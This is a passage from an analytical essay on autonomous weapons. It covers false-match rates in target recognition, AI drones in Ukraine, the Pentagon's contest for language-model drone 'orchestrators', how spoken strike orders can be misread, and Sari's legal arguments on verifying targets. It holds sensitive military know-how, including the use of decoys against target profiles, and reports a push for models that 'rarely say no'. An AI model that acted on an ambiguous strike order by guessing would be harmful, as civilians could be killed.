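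Yet *f* matters most where civilians greatly outnumber targets, and a small *f* takes many tests to measure. To be 95% confident that a profile matches fewer than 0.2% of lorries, engineers would have to test it on about 1,500 of them with no false matches. The lorries and backgrounds would also have to resemble those in the area where the army plans to use the weapon, or the result could be as misleading as a high score on the training scenes.

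### What the war in Ukraine adds

The war in Ukraine provides more training data than any test site can. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of footage from the war to train AI for drones. This should reduce the problem that Liezenga and colleagues found, at least for vehicles and landscapes like those in the footage, but it may help much less in a desert or jungle war. Both sides in Ukraine also constantly change their camouflage and decoys, so some of the footage will be out of date before the drones fly.

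AI drones are spreading quickly in the war, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), and jamming may become less effective against them. That makes visual deception more important. Camouflage stops a real target from matching the target profile, while a decoy is a worthless object that does match it. An army can therefore exploit the difference between what fits the profile and what the profile is meant to describe, and decoys placed near houses would draw strikes towards civilians.

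Soldiers' accounts suggest that the software can be very useful. Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив* quotes praise for AI that picks out a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a small square, when the operator may not see it at all. This is a military advantage, but it may leave the operator with no independent way to check the match. If the operator can see only the square, a human decision to attack may add little protection against a wrong match.

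Published figures tend to describe speed and scale. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* advertises the detection of Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds. That figure does not measure how many detections were correct, or how many civilian vehicles such as tractors the software also marked. Drone crews record the tanks they destroy, but estimating *f* would require a count of all the civilian vehicles the software examined, both those it marked and those it correctly ignored. Armies may have such records and good reasons to keep them secret, since an enemy could use them to design better decoys.

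In *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, Katola (2026) reports that investigators examined the wreckage of a Russian drone, apparently the one that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July. They found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image recognition on board, and object-recognition software that was unencrypted and still readable. This single case cannot show how often such weapons kill civilians, or whether these deaths resulted from a poor target profile, a badly chosen area or an attacker who did not care whether it hit civilians.

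The software could help answer part of that question. If enough of it survived, investigators could run it on thousands of pictures of Ukrainian buses, ambulances and farm vehicles and count how many it marked as targets. They could then measure the false-match rate of a weapon that had been used, without the cooperation of the army that sent it.

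## What happens when orders are given in ordinary language?

Language models now let an operator type or speak an order to a group of drones. Software works out which vehicles, places and limits the words refer to before any sensor reading is compared with a target profile. A mistake at this stage can send a drone to the wrong truck even if its target recognition is flawless.

### The Pentagon's contest

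In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest worth up to $100 million for software that lets one person direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit's announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), describes an "orchestrator" that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, wanted troops to use "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus.

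Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes sample orders from the guidance for companies. In one, the vehicles must hold position and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The order doesn't define a threat or specify whether the vehicles should then report, follow or attack it.

The question matters because the contest covers more than moving vehicles. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that the Pentagon planned five phases over six months, and that the later ones include acquiring targets and eventually engaging them. The contest has taken longer than planned. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that on 19 November the department was still promising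 to publish the results once the contest was complete.

A related Pentagon experiment in January shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a person or a drone chose the targets. In a short video, a leader drone and three followers strike three simulated tanks. The narrator says the leader "will identify what needs to be hit". But the contractor Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. If Auterion is right, the operator ordered strikes on specific objects. The narrator's words would also fit an order to strike any object of a certain class.

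Companies are also developing such software outside the contest. Scout AI, an American start-up, is building a model called Fury on top of existing language models. OODA Loop reports that the company intends it for logistics first and autonomous weapons soon afterwards. In a demonstration in California, Fury received an order to destroy a truck 500 metres east of an airfield. Scout AI describes the software drawing up a plan, submitting it to the commander for approval, and then giving each vehicle its task in natural language. TechSpot adds that smaller models on the ground vehicle and the drones issued commands of their own. A drone then attacked the truck, which was unarmed and there for the test.

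A condition in the commander's order must stay intact through several rewordings before it reaches the drone that carries the explosive. One successful mission cannot show how often that happens.

### What the AI developers allow

Developers of the leading language models have taken different positions on this work. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI entered the contest and, according to The Decoder, are collaborating on the whole project. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google submitted a successful proposal but withdrew in February after an internal ethics review.

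Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. The company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and said AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a court in Washington upheld one designation in September by two votes to one. A judge in San Francisco had struck down the other in August as unlawful retaliation.

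OpenAI joined the contest through defence companies. *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (Bloomberg, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or decide on targets. Several defence officials also wanted to restrict generative AI to translation.

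That restriction is unclear because choosing a target could count as part of translating an order. Suppose the commander orders the drones to "destroy the enemy truck by the bridge". If the language model turns this into the coordinates of one truck, it has chosen the target. If it only produces a form that reads "object: truck; status: enemy; place: bridge", it has not selected a target, and a person or another system has to do so.

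OpenAI's general terms raise a similar problem. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists directing autonomous weapons among the uses OpenAI will not allow, but the contract itself bans this only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since the 2023 directive allows the Pentagon to approve weapons that select their own targets, the clause may exclude little. As further safeguards, OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, under its own safety controls, and it argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself. But a model in the cloud could interpret an order before launch, and a drone with simpler software could then carry out that interpretation without a connection to the model.

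In principles it published in July, OpenAI said that people must make informed decisions about the type of target, the duration and the area, but accepted that appropriate human judgement does not require a human decision on every action. This position resembles the second view, though OpenAI does not limit targets to objects that are military by nature. The position also makes the translation step more important, because software that fills in a missing area or duration makes a decision that OpenAI wants people to make.

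### One order, word by word

Suppose a drone watching a river crossing has five trucks in view when its operator says, "Destroy the enemy truck by the bridge."

| Truck | Distance from the bridge | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m | An army truck carrying shells |
| B | 180 m | An army truck parked under trees |
| C | 60 m | A white civilian lorry that enemy soldiers have just loaded with shells |
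| D | 20 m | A farmer's truck |
| E | 10 m | A burnt-out army truck |

When a word in an order is unclear, the system can ask the operator, choose a meaning itself, or stop. Asking returns the decision to a human, while choosing gives the machine more latitude to interpret the order. Stopping avoids giving the machine that latitude but may let the target escape.

An operator who says "enemy" may have watched truck A for an hour and already know whose it is, in which case the word only helps the system find the right truck. Or the operator may know nothing about any of the trucks and mean whichever one turns out to be the enemy's. Philosophers of language call the first use, which points to a known thing, "referential" and the second, which covers whatever fits, "attributive". The same sentence can therefore be an order for a designated object or for a class, depending on which use the operator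 intends.

In the attributive case, the system has to decide what makes a truck an enemy truck. If it goes by appearance, it will include the wreck and exclude lorry C, which may be a lawful target because of its cargo. If it goes by use, it needs to have seen the loading. A camera cannot determine this reliably, and a system that chose for itself would be deciding a vehicle's legal status, so it should ask for clarification and stop if it gets no answer.

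When an order refers to a "truck", the software must decide which stored target profile the word means before recognition errors become an issue. People often use words loosely. If the operator and her colleagues have spent the morning calling a mobile missile launcher "the truck", a system that takes the word literally will look for the wrong thing. A system that takes account of the earlier conversation may do better, but it will have extended the order to a launcher based on its own inference. The system can easily check with the operator by showing her a picture of the vehicle it would look for. If it has lost contact, it could fall back on the narrowest ordinary meaning of "truck", though it might then find nothing.

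If "by" means within 50 metres, it covers trucks A, D and E. A limit of 100 metres adds C, and 200 metres adds B. The distance is therefore an operating limit, which supporters of the second view want a human to set. A system that stopped at every vague distance would be useless, because people rarely give distances in metres. The system could reasonably propose a number, provided the operator sees it and can change it. If there are two bridges, however, a number won't settle which one she means, so the system needs to ask.

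In an order such as "destroy the enemy truck at the bridge," the most useful word is the first "the," because it implies that there is exactly one such truck. If the system finds none, the truck may have left, or the system may be observing the wrong bridge. If it finds two, another truck may have arrived, or the system may have misinterpreted the description. Either result is a warning that the order doesn't match the scene, which an order to destroy "any enemy truck" would not provide. The system should then ask for clarification or stop. If it instead picks the likelier of two trucks, or strikes both, it is in effect treating an order for one object as an order for a class.

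Finding exactly one match is reassuring but doesn't prove that it is the right one. Suppose the operator means truck B, which she thinks of as "by the bridge" although it is 180 metres away. A system that searches within 50 metres of the bridge and excludes wrecks and civilian vehicles will find only truck A. Because it finds a single match, it will destroy the wrong truck without asking her which one she meant.

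**"Destroy."** If the operator wants to stop the shells from reaching the enemy's guns, disabling the truck's engine might be enough. Blowing up a truck full of shells 40 metres from the bridge could also damage a bridge that her own side needs, so the system might have to choose between warheads or wait until the truck has moved. It also has to decide when the mission is complete. Scout AI's software ends a mission by assessing the damage. If such an assessment found the truck damaged but not destroyed, the order might seem to call for another strike, but by then people may have run over to help the driver. Limiting the order to one strike and requiring the system to ask the operator before another would remove most of this discretion.

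If a system interprets each of the order's five words correctly 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it gets the whole order right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Context will often raise this figure, since knowing which truck the operator means settles several words at once. Context can also lower the figure if a wrong assumption about the truck leads the system to misinterpret the other words.

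### When should the system ask?

A simple calculation gives a rough answer. Let *p* be the probability that the system's preferred interpretation is right, *w* the cost of striking the wrong thing, and *q* the cost of asking, which is mostly delay. If the operator always answers correctly, asking is better whenever

(1 − *p*)*w* > *q*.

If a wrong strike is a thousand times worse than the delay caused by asking, the system should ask unless it is more than 99.9% sure. If the truck is about to fire on a crowded barracks, so that a wrong strike is only ten times worse than waiting, the threshold falls to 90%. Someone has to set this ratio, and if engineers build the same one into the software for every mission, they make part of the commander's judgement for her.

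The calculation also depends on the system's stated confidence matching its actual accuracy. A system that reports 99.9% confidence but is right only 95% of the time will strike the wrong target in about one of every twenty such orders, without asking anyone first.

When the link fails, the system can only choose an interpretation or stop. Under the contest guidance, the orchestrator must work with intermittent communications and may eventually have to run without access to the cloud. It must also show realistically what the vehicles can do on their own and whether they are in contact, "preventing false assumptions of control". This requirement is useful because an operator who knows that the drone will lose contact behind the next hill can clarify any ambiguous wording beforehand.

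Militaries have reasons to dislike a system that keeps stopping. Breaking Defense describes the technical challenge as making software that adapts its plan to new information without freezing and asking for instructions. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

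A model that won't discuss weapons at all is useless to a drone crew, but one that asks "which of these two trucks?" is helping the crew do what it intended. Developers who reduce refusals should therefore check that they have not also trained the model to guess at unclear orders. A single task-completion rate would hide this problem, because it would count a pause before an ambiguous strike as a failure.

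A fair test would give a system many orders, some clear and some ambiguous, and record how often it asks for clarification when it should, how often it asks unnecessarily, and how often it acts on a wrong interpretation. All three figures are necessary. A system can score perfectly on the first by asking about every order, which would soon teach its operators to answer without thinking. The Pentagon's contest could produce these figures if the published results include more than the winners' names.

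Tests with household robots could answer only part of the question. If a robot is told "bring me the cup" and there are two cups on the table, researchers can see whether it notices the ambiguity. A weapon ordered to strike "the truck" probably needs much the same skill when there are two trucks. But the person who wants the cup can send the robot back if it brings the wrong one, and nobody is disguising objects to deceive it. These tests may therefore reveal a weakness that a weapon would share, but good results would not show that the weapon is safe.

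### Limits that a menu cannot express

The best argument for plain language is that it lets commanders state limits that a menu has no setting for. An operator could add, "Only if it's still on this side of the river, and not while anyone is crossing the bridge. If you lose contact, come home." If she could only choose target types and search areas from a menu, she might have to leave out the condition about people on the bridge. Speech is also faster than typing, and Breaking Defense points out that troops in combat want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings.

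Plain language may also help commanders understand a target profile, as Article 36 wants them to. If software can explain in words that a profile also matches fuel tankers, more commanders may know what they are authorising.

However, people can ask for things that the drone cannot do. "Don't strike if there are children in the cab" is a clear and humane order, but a drone whose camera shows only the roof cannot follow it. A menu offers only the settings its designers provided, whereas a language model may accept the condition anyway. The operator may then approve a strike that she would have refused if she had known that nothing would check the cab. This is worse than not having the option, because she thinks she has taken a precaution. The software therefore needs information about what the drone's sensors can detect, and must reject any condition they can't check.

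Fluent language can hide a vague order. If the operator says "deal with the trucks around the bridge" and the system answers "Understood, I will neutralise the enemy vehicles near the crossing", the exchange sounds professional but leaves open which trucks are targets and how close to the bridge they must be. The reply also replaces "trucks" with the broader "vehicles".

### Reading the order back

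Pilots repeat an air traffic controller's instructions aloud so that the controller can catch mistakes. An orchestrator could also repeat the orders it receives before activation, like the rescue vehicle that Hepworth and colleagues imagine.

If a system repeats an order word for word, the operator can catch mishearing, which is a real danger on a noisy battlefield, but not misinterpretation. Suppose the system gets 10 orders in 100 wrong, 2 because it misheard the words and 8 because it misinterpreted them. Even a perfectly attentive operator can catch only the 2 from the repeated words. To give her a chance of catching the other 8, the system has to show how it interpreted the order.

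| Part of the order | Repeating the words | Showing the interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "enemy" | "Enemy truck" | "Enemy because you designated it at 10:40; I have not confirmed this" |
| "truck" | "Truck" | A current picture with one vehicle outlined |
| "by the bridge" | "By the bridge" | "Within 50 m of the north bridge", drawn on a map |
| "the" | "The truck" | "Two vehicles match. Which one?" |
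| "destroy" | "Destroy" | "One strike with the small warhead; I will ask before another" |

The right-hand column takes longer to read, and an operator under pressure may approve it uncritically. Designers could reduce the burden by leaving out what is obvious and emphasising whatever the software had to fill in. For example, an operator who specified 50 metres has less need to see the distance repeated than one who only said "by" and left the software to supply a distance.

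Showing the operator how the software interpreted her order can also change how specific the order is. If she approves a picture of truck A, she has designated one object, however loosely she first described it. If she approves "army trucks within 200 metres until noon", she has ordered an attack on a class and can see that she has. This distinction would help in applying the UN draft, which exempts a weapon when the people responsible determine the specific target. A state might claim that its officer did so just by saying "the truck", although software selected which truck that was. A record of the order, the interpretation and what the operator saw when she approved it would show whether the officer or the software chose the target.

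Approval covers only the plan the operator saw, but Scout AI's software keeps adjusting the plan as the situation changes. Taking a different route to truck A is a harmless adjustment. If truck A drives away and the software substitutes truck B because it also fits the wording of the order, the drone would be about to attack a target the operator never approved. The confirmation should therefore specify which changes need new approval, and a change of target should always be one of them. Under that rule, a drone that cannot contact its operator would have to let truck B go.

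## When must a human judge the particular target?

An operator who approves a picture of a particular truck can check it before the drone attacks. If she instead approves "any army truck that comes near the bridge before noon", she cannot check the truck that the drone will hit, because it may not have arrived yet. The law requires attackers to verify their targets, so either judging the description and the area counts as verification, or some of the checking has to happen after she activates the drone.

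Human troops receive orders like this all the time. A commander can tell a patrol to attack any launcher it finds in a valley, and whoever finds one must check it before firing. According to Sari, the British military's legal manual extends responsibility for precautions from commanders-in-chief down to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, as long as they have some discretion over how to carry out the attack. If a drone replaces the patrol, nobody in the valley has that responsibility, and the last person who had it is the one who activated the drone.

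### What verification involves

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, the people planning or deciding on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the targets are military objectives and not civilians or civilian objects, that they have no special protection, and that nothing else in the Protocol forbids attacking them.

The article does not list the steps. Sari derives four from its wording, its drafting history and military manuals. For a launcher parked under some trees, they might look like this:

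1. *Gathering information.* A drone crew films the vehicle, and an analyst collects reports of enemy activity nearby.
2. *Assessing reliability.* Someone asks how old the reports are, whether they come from independent sources, and whether the vehicle could be a decoy.
3. *Legal characterisation.* Someone applies the legal definition of a military objective to these facts.
4. *Individuation.* Just before the strike, the crew confirms that the vehicle in its sights is the one that passed the earlier checks.

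Attackers do not have to be certain that a target is lawful. The states that negotiated the Protocol rejected a duty to "ensure" that a target was military. They required only what is feasible, meaning what is practicable given humanitarian and military considerations. Countries differ on how much doubt is acceptable. Norway's manual permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and on the harm that an error would do.

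The duty to verify a target continues until the strike. An enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the unit using it moves elsewhere, so a headquarters on an approved target list may no longer be one when the attack comes. In NATO's targeting process, lawyers and staff approve a target based on the description in their files, sometimes weeks in advance. Sari concludes that the target is fully verified only when the crew about to attack positively identifies the real object.

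### Why a class is not enough

Sari's central claim is that the duty applies to the particular object rather than to its class. Mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but this does not establish that an object a sensor has just detected is a launcher rather than a lorry.

The drafting history supports him. In 1958 the ICRC proposed rules under which a target had to belong to a category of recognised military importance and also be "duly identified". The second requirement would have been pointless if belonging to such a category were enough.

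Sari also cites judgments of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In a case about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the defence could not simply assert that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the target and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the appeals judges refused to treat attacks as lawful just because of the kind of zone they took place in, and required evidence about the people targeted in specific incidents.

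These judgments are good evidence that an attacker cannot treat everything in an area as military merely because some of it is. They are weaker evidence about when a human must do the checking, because neither case involved a commander with strong reason to believe that everything the weapon could hit was military. A commander might have such reason if, for example, he or she knows that the only ships in a stretch of sea are enemy warships.

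Lawyers also disagree about whether a class of targets can count as specific under a related rule, which forbids attacks not directed at a "specific military objective" (SIPRI, 2023). Even if a class can count, the problem in the valley remains, because something still has to establish that the object about to be hit belongs to the class.

### A weapon that hunts radars

Sari uses two examples, based on manufacturers' descriptions of real weapons, to work out who does each part of verification. One is Harpy, the Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars. A crew can launch it without knowing where any radar is. It flies to a preset area, circles, and searches for radar emissions. When it detects a signal, it checks it against a stored library of hostile air-defence systems. If the signal matches, Harpy dives on the radar, but it breaks off if the radar stops emitting before impact.

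Humans do the legal characterisation before launch. They decide that active hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, build the library of signals and set how close a match must be. Harpy then gathers information by listening for signals, assesses the reliability of that information by checking whether the match is close enough, and singles out the target by identifying a particular emitter as a hostile radar.

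Sari considers the machine's share modest for two reasons. A hostile emission is what defines the target class, so Harpy applies the humans' definition almost directly when it recognises one. Harpy also attacks as soon as it confirms the match, so it does not have to follow one object among many while it waits.

This depends on the library. A signal can identify a model of radar but not necessarily its operator, since several countries may have bought the same model. Individuating targets is therefore as simple for Harpy as Sari suggests only if all the matching radars in the area belong to the enemy. Even then, the signal can't be used to determine whether the attack would harm civilians, such as those in a school next door.

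Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, describes the human role less favourably. In Saxon's account, the last human decision is to launch the missile, which is not a judgement about a target. This is compatible with Sari's analysis, since humans have judged the class of target but not the particular radar. The crew may not have judged even the class, because engineers could have compiled the library years earlier.

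How armies use Harpy is less clear. Its manufacturer told Saxon in 2015 that a person always takes part in acquiring targets, and that the loitering mode did not exist in current systems. Yet the company's promotional material described Harpy loitering for many hours and attacking radars autonomously.

### A weapon that hunts vehicles

The other example is modelled on SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael. The bomb has a camera and software that learns what a type of target looks like. In standard use, a human selects the type and assigns a particular target to each bomb. Rafael has said that the user's policy determines whether a bomb may attack something else if it cannot find its assigned target. The company has also said that it might later add automatic selection of a second target.

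Sari imagines a weapon that goes further. Its operator sends it to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, without knowing where any of them are. The weapon finds and classifies vehicles, ranks those that qualify as targets and divides its attack among them. It then tracks each chosen vehicle and checks the match again before striking.

| Part of verification | Harpy | The vehicle hunter |
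|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Humans supply the library; the weapon listens for emissions | Humans supply the target profiles; the weapon searches with a camera |
| Assessing reliability | Humans set the required match; the weapon applies it to each signal | Humans set the required match; the weapon applies it to each vehicle's appearance |
| Legal characterisation | Humans, for hostile radars as a class | Humans, for each class of vehicle, unless the weapon alters its own profiles |
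| Individuation | The weapon, from the emission that defines the class | The weapon, by classifying a vehicle and keeping track of it |

The division looks similar, but the vehicle-hunting weapon has more to determine. It recognises a gun by learned proxy features, which may also fit a wreck or construction machinery. It also has to keep track of the right vehicle between detection and strike. If a gun and a lorry enter a tunnel together, the weapon has to tell them apart when they come out.

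Under Article 57(3) of the Protocol, an attacker who can choose between several military objectives that offer a similar advantage must choose the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least. Sari thinks this rule may apply to a weapon that chooses between targets. If so, designers cannot have the weapon rank targets by military value alone.

The most serious concern is a weapon that adjusts its own target profiles or the level of certainty it requires, because it would partly change the humans' legal characterisation instead of just applying it.

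A fixed level of certainty is hard to reconcile with Sari's own view that the right level depends on the circumstances. A 90% match might be enough on an empty ridge but far too low beside a village. If the weapon may search both places on one flight, whoever sets the level has to apply the stricter level to both, vary it by area, or exclude the village.

### Judging every strike at activation

The ICRC would have the human finish the legal assessment before activating the weapon, by judging every possible strike over the whole area and period of use. It bases this partly on its view of when an attack starts. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". The ICRC treats each selection and engagement of an object as an attack, but holds that the attack begins when a human activates the weapon, even if the strike comes hours later.

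Its first reason is that humans must make the legal assessments, and by definition no human intervenes after activation. Its second is that, under the 1996 rules on mines, several of the duties that normally govern attacks apply when someone lays the mine, before anything sets it off.

The argument from human assessment will not persuade those who, like Sari, think a machine may do some of the assessing. The comparison with mines is stronger, because states agreed to the rules on mines even though soldiers laying a mine don't know who its victim will be. It supports the view that legal duties can apply early, but does not establish that none remain later. SIPRI (2021) lists the timing of legal duties among the questions that autonomous weapons raise.

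A calculation shows how demanding the ICRC's requirement is. Suppose a launcher could appear at any of ten places, and the commander has checked that no civilians are at any of them. Each hour, civilians have an independent 1% chance of arriving at each place. The chance that at least one of the ten checks is out of date is about 10% after one hour and about 45% after six. If the commander limits the weapon to two places and one hour, the chance falls to about 2%.

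Some arrivals are foreseeable, such as those at a market that opens at nine. A commander who ignores the market has not met the ICRC's requirement, even if nobody comes.

### Sari's dilemma

Sari thinks the ICRC's position cannot work for verification, however tight the limits are. His argument runs as follows:

1. Verification includes confirming the particular object that the weapon is about to strike.
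2. When a human activates a weapon with a class order, nobody has yet selected a particular object.
3. Part of the verification therefore has to take place after activation.
4. If only humans may make the legal assessments involved, and no human takes part after activation, nobody can complete the verification.

Anyone who holds that machines may never make legal assessments must therefore accept that no autonomous weapon can be used lawfully. Lieblich and Benvenisti, who think autonomous weapons are already unlawful, can accept this, but the ICRC cannot easily do so because it wants to prohibit only some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

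Sari gives up the claim that legal assessments belong only to humans. He finds nothing in the article that reserves verification to them, and he thinks a machine can even apply the rule that an attacker in doubt must presume an object to be civilian. The machine can do this without feeling doubt, by holding fire when its confidence is below a set level. Humans remain responsible for setting that level sensibly.

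Sari does limit delegation. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify targets, so a human who could verify a target more reliably must do so, other things being equal. But if waiting for a human would destroy nearly all the military advantage, he would allow a capable machine to carry out all four parts, provided the benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of his argument, adds that the operator must be able to anticipate how the system will perform a task and account for its performance afterwards.

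His examples do not support delegating all four parts, because in both of them humans complete the legal characterisation before launch. The examples make a good case that a machine can recognise a member of a class, but deciding which classes are lawful targets is quite a different task.

Delegation may also leave nobody to punish for a mistake. As SIPRI explains, a machine cannot bear criminal responsibility under the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, and a person commits a war crime only with the required state of mind. If a commander reasonably relied on a well-tested weapon that then hit a bus, it would be hard to show that the commander committed a crime. If the state's forces had done everything feasible, the state might not have broken the verification rule either.

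### The best reply to the dilemma

The ICRC can answer that a person may judge an object without being able to point to it. A cook who has checked every mushroom in a basket knows that whichever one a guest picks will be safe. A commander who knows that every source of a certain radar signal in a bay is an enemy warship has likewise judged each of those ships. When the weapon homes in on one of them, the commander learns which ship it was but has no new reason to ask whether it was a lawful target.

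On this account, humans complete the legal assessment before launch and the machine only recognises an object. The ICRC already accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, so it can call some autonomous weapons lawful without letting any of them make a legal judgement.

The reply also notes that "individuation" means something different under a class order. Normally the crew confirms that the vehicle in its sights is the same one that passed the earlier checks. Under a class order no vehicle has passed them, so the weapon confirms only that the object belongs to the approved class. Whether it belongs is mainly a question of fact, at least when the humans have defined the class clearly.

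Sari objects that collecting sensor data and matching it to a profile are not purely technical, because they are part of what the verification rule requires. He is right that they are part of the legal duty, but someone can carry out part of a legal duty by finding facts, and commanders already rely on instruments for this. An instrument used in this way does not necessarily make a legal judgement.

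Whether the reply works depends on the limits set on the weapon. The cook can't judge the whole basket in advance if people keep adding mushrooms to it. A commander who lets a weapon search a populated valley all day does not know that everything matching its profile is a lawful target, and can at most expect that most of it will be. Limits on area, time and target type let the commander know something about every object the weapon could strike, and that knowledge makes the advance judgement a real one. It is easier to get for Harpy over open sea than for the vehicle hunter near a town, where the commander would also have to know what else the weapon's learned features match.

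In the Lieber Institute article, Sari adds that the ICRC's position conflicts with its own statements. The ICRC agrees with a group of legal experts who warned that classifying objects in advance "would negate the obligation to continually validate" a target. But the ICRC makes a partial exception for objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Because these are the only objects it would let autonomous weapons attack, the exception greatly weakens the objection to classifying objects in advance.

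Sari's other example of a conflict is more troublesome. The ICRC wants attackers to keep collecting information during an attack, as far as feasible. If the weapon is out of contact, often only the weapon can do this. The ICRC could reply that the human can feasibly do nothing more at that point, but it also holds that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse an attacker from a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. A commander who could send a remotely piloted drone to look at each radar first may therefore have to use that drone if a closer look would reduce the risk to civilians.

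The ICRC can accept this result, which leaves autonomous weapons for situations where a closer look is not feasible or would protect nobody. It would still have to concede that verification is not complete at activation in the sense Sari describes, because the weapon has not yet recognised anything. The risk in conceding this is that a state that sent drones to attack vehicles across a whole province could also say that humans had settled the law and the machines were only finding facts. The limits on area, time and target type would have to rule out such an attack, because the distinction between law and fact would not.

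### Proportionality when the target is unknown

Even if a weapon recognises a launcher correctly, the strike may be disproportionate because of the people nearby. Sari argues that nobody can weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage without knowing the actual target and its surroundings. He concludes that, if the weapon selects the target, the proportionality rule applies only after activation.

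This is less convincing than his argument about verification. The rule forbids *launching* an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, so it requires a forecast. If it applied only once the weapon had chosen a target, it would let a commander release the weapon over a town without a forecast, and after release it might be too late for any human to make one. Sari does not accept that result. He says planners remain bound by the rule and must arrange for the weapon's use to comply with it. But to do so, they need some idea of the harm the possible strikes might cause, which brings them close to the ICRC's advance assessment.

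A commander can make that assessment by looking at the worst case. Suppose a launcher could be at one of four places. A strike would probably harm nobody on the ridge or in the orchard, one civilian at the barn and seven at the farmhouse, for an average of two. Suppose also, for illustration, that destroying the launcher would justify harm to two civilians but no more. The average then looks acceptable, but a strike at the farmhouse would be unacceptable. Since the ICRC requires every possible strike to be lawful, the commander has to exclude the farmhouse or not send the weapon.

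The military advantage of destroying a target can also vary. If aircraft need to pass a line of six radars tonight, destroying one of them may help a great deal, but destroying another after the aircraft are home may achieve little. Britain, France, Germany and several other states emphasise the advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC replies that such an attack must be a finite event with defined limits, so a commander cannot justify a late strike by pointing to the wider war.

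A commander who doesn't know what the weapon will hit can make sure of complying with the law by comparing the most civilian harm a strike could cause with the least military value it could have. This protects civilians if the estimates are good, but it rules out some strikes that a person at the scene would have found lawful. The estimates are hardest in cities, where damage to electricity or water supplies can harm people far from the explosion.

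### Three ways to weigh the harm after launch

If planners cannot settle proportionality beforehand, Sari sees three options, one of which is to bring a human back in. The weapon finds a target, sends pictures of it and its surroundings, and waits for an answer. This takes time and needs a working radio link, and in the Lieber Institute article Sari calls this option "operationally self-defeating." That seems too strong as a general rule. A loitering munition with hours of fuel loses little by waiting a minute over a parked launcher, and its search has still saved the operator a lot of work. The delay matters much more against a radar that switches on only briefly, and it makes the option useless against a missile seconds from impact. The human also needs to see enough to judge the strike, since a close-up of the launcher may leave out the farmhouse.

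Automating the judgement would avoid the delay, but the weapon would need abilities that, according to Sari, nearly everyone agrees current AI lacks, because proportionality requires judgements about context and value. Better software could improve the estimate of how many people are nearby. Someone would still have to decide how much harm the military advantage could justify. A commander might set a maximum before launch, such as one civilian, but would have to do so without knowing the target. That limit could be too strict for a launcher about to fire on a city and too loose for one that has broken down.

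The remaining option is to have the weapon break off its attack whenever civilians may be at risk. This is technically easier, because the weapon does not have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but it makes the weapon much less useful. The proportionality rule also covers damage to civilian property, so the weapon would have to break off near an empty barn as well as an occupied house. It could seldom strike in most inhabited areas. An enemy who learned this could protect launchers by illegally parking them beside houses, which would put more civilians in danger.

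Breaking off also works only if the weapon detects the civilians. Suppose it finds ten launchers, four of them near people, and it detects people 90% of the time. On average, it will carry out 0.4 of those four attacks without anyone having weighed the harm. People inside buildings will be harder to detect than people in the open, so the weapon could carry out more of these attacks near occupied buildings. For a weapon without a radio link, this may still be the best of the three options, because holding fire by mistake does not break the rule, whereas striking by mistake might. The commander would still need to choose an area where few civilians are likely to be present.

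## Does a precise order show that the human understood the target?

Asking a human to approve each strike helps only if the human makes a real judgement. A person can approve an attack on one named target and still have little control over it if a machine proposed the target and the person had neither the time nor the information to disagree. The best-documented cases involve decision-support systems, and rules written only for autonomous weapons do not cover those systems.

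### Lavender and the Gospel

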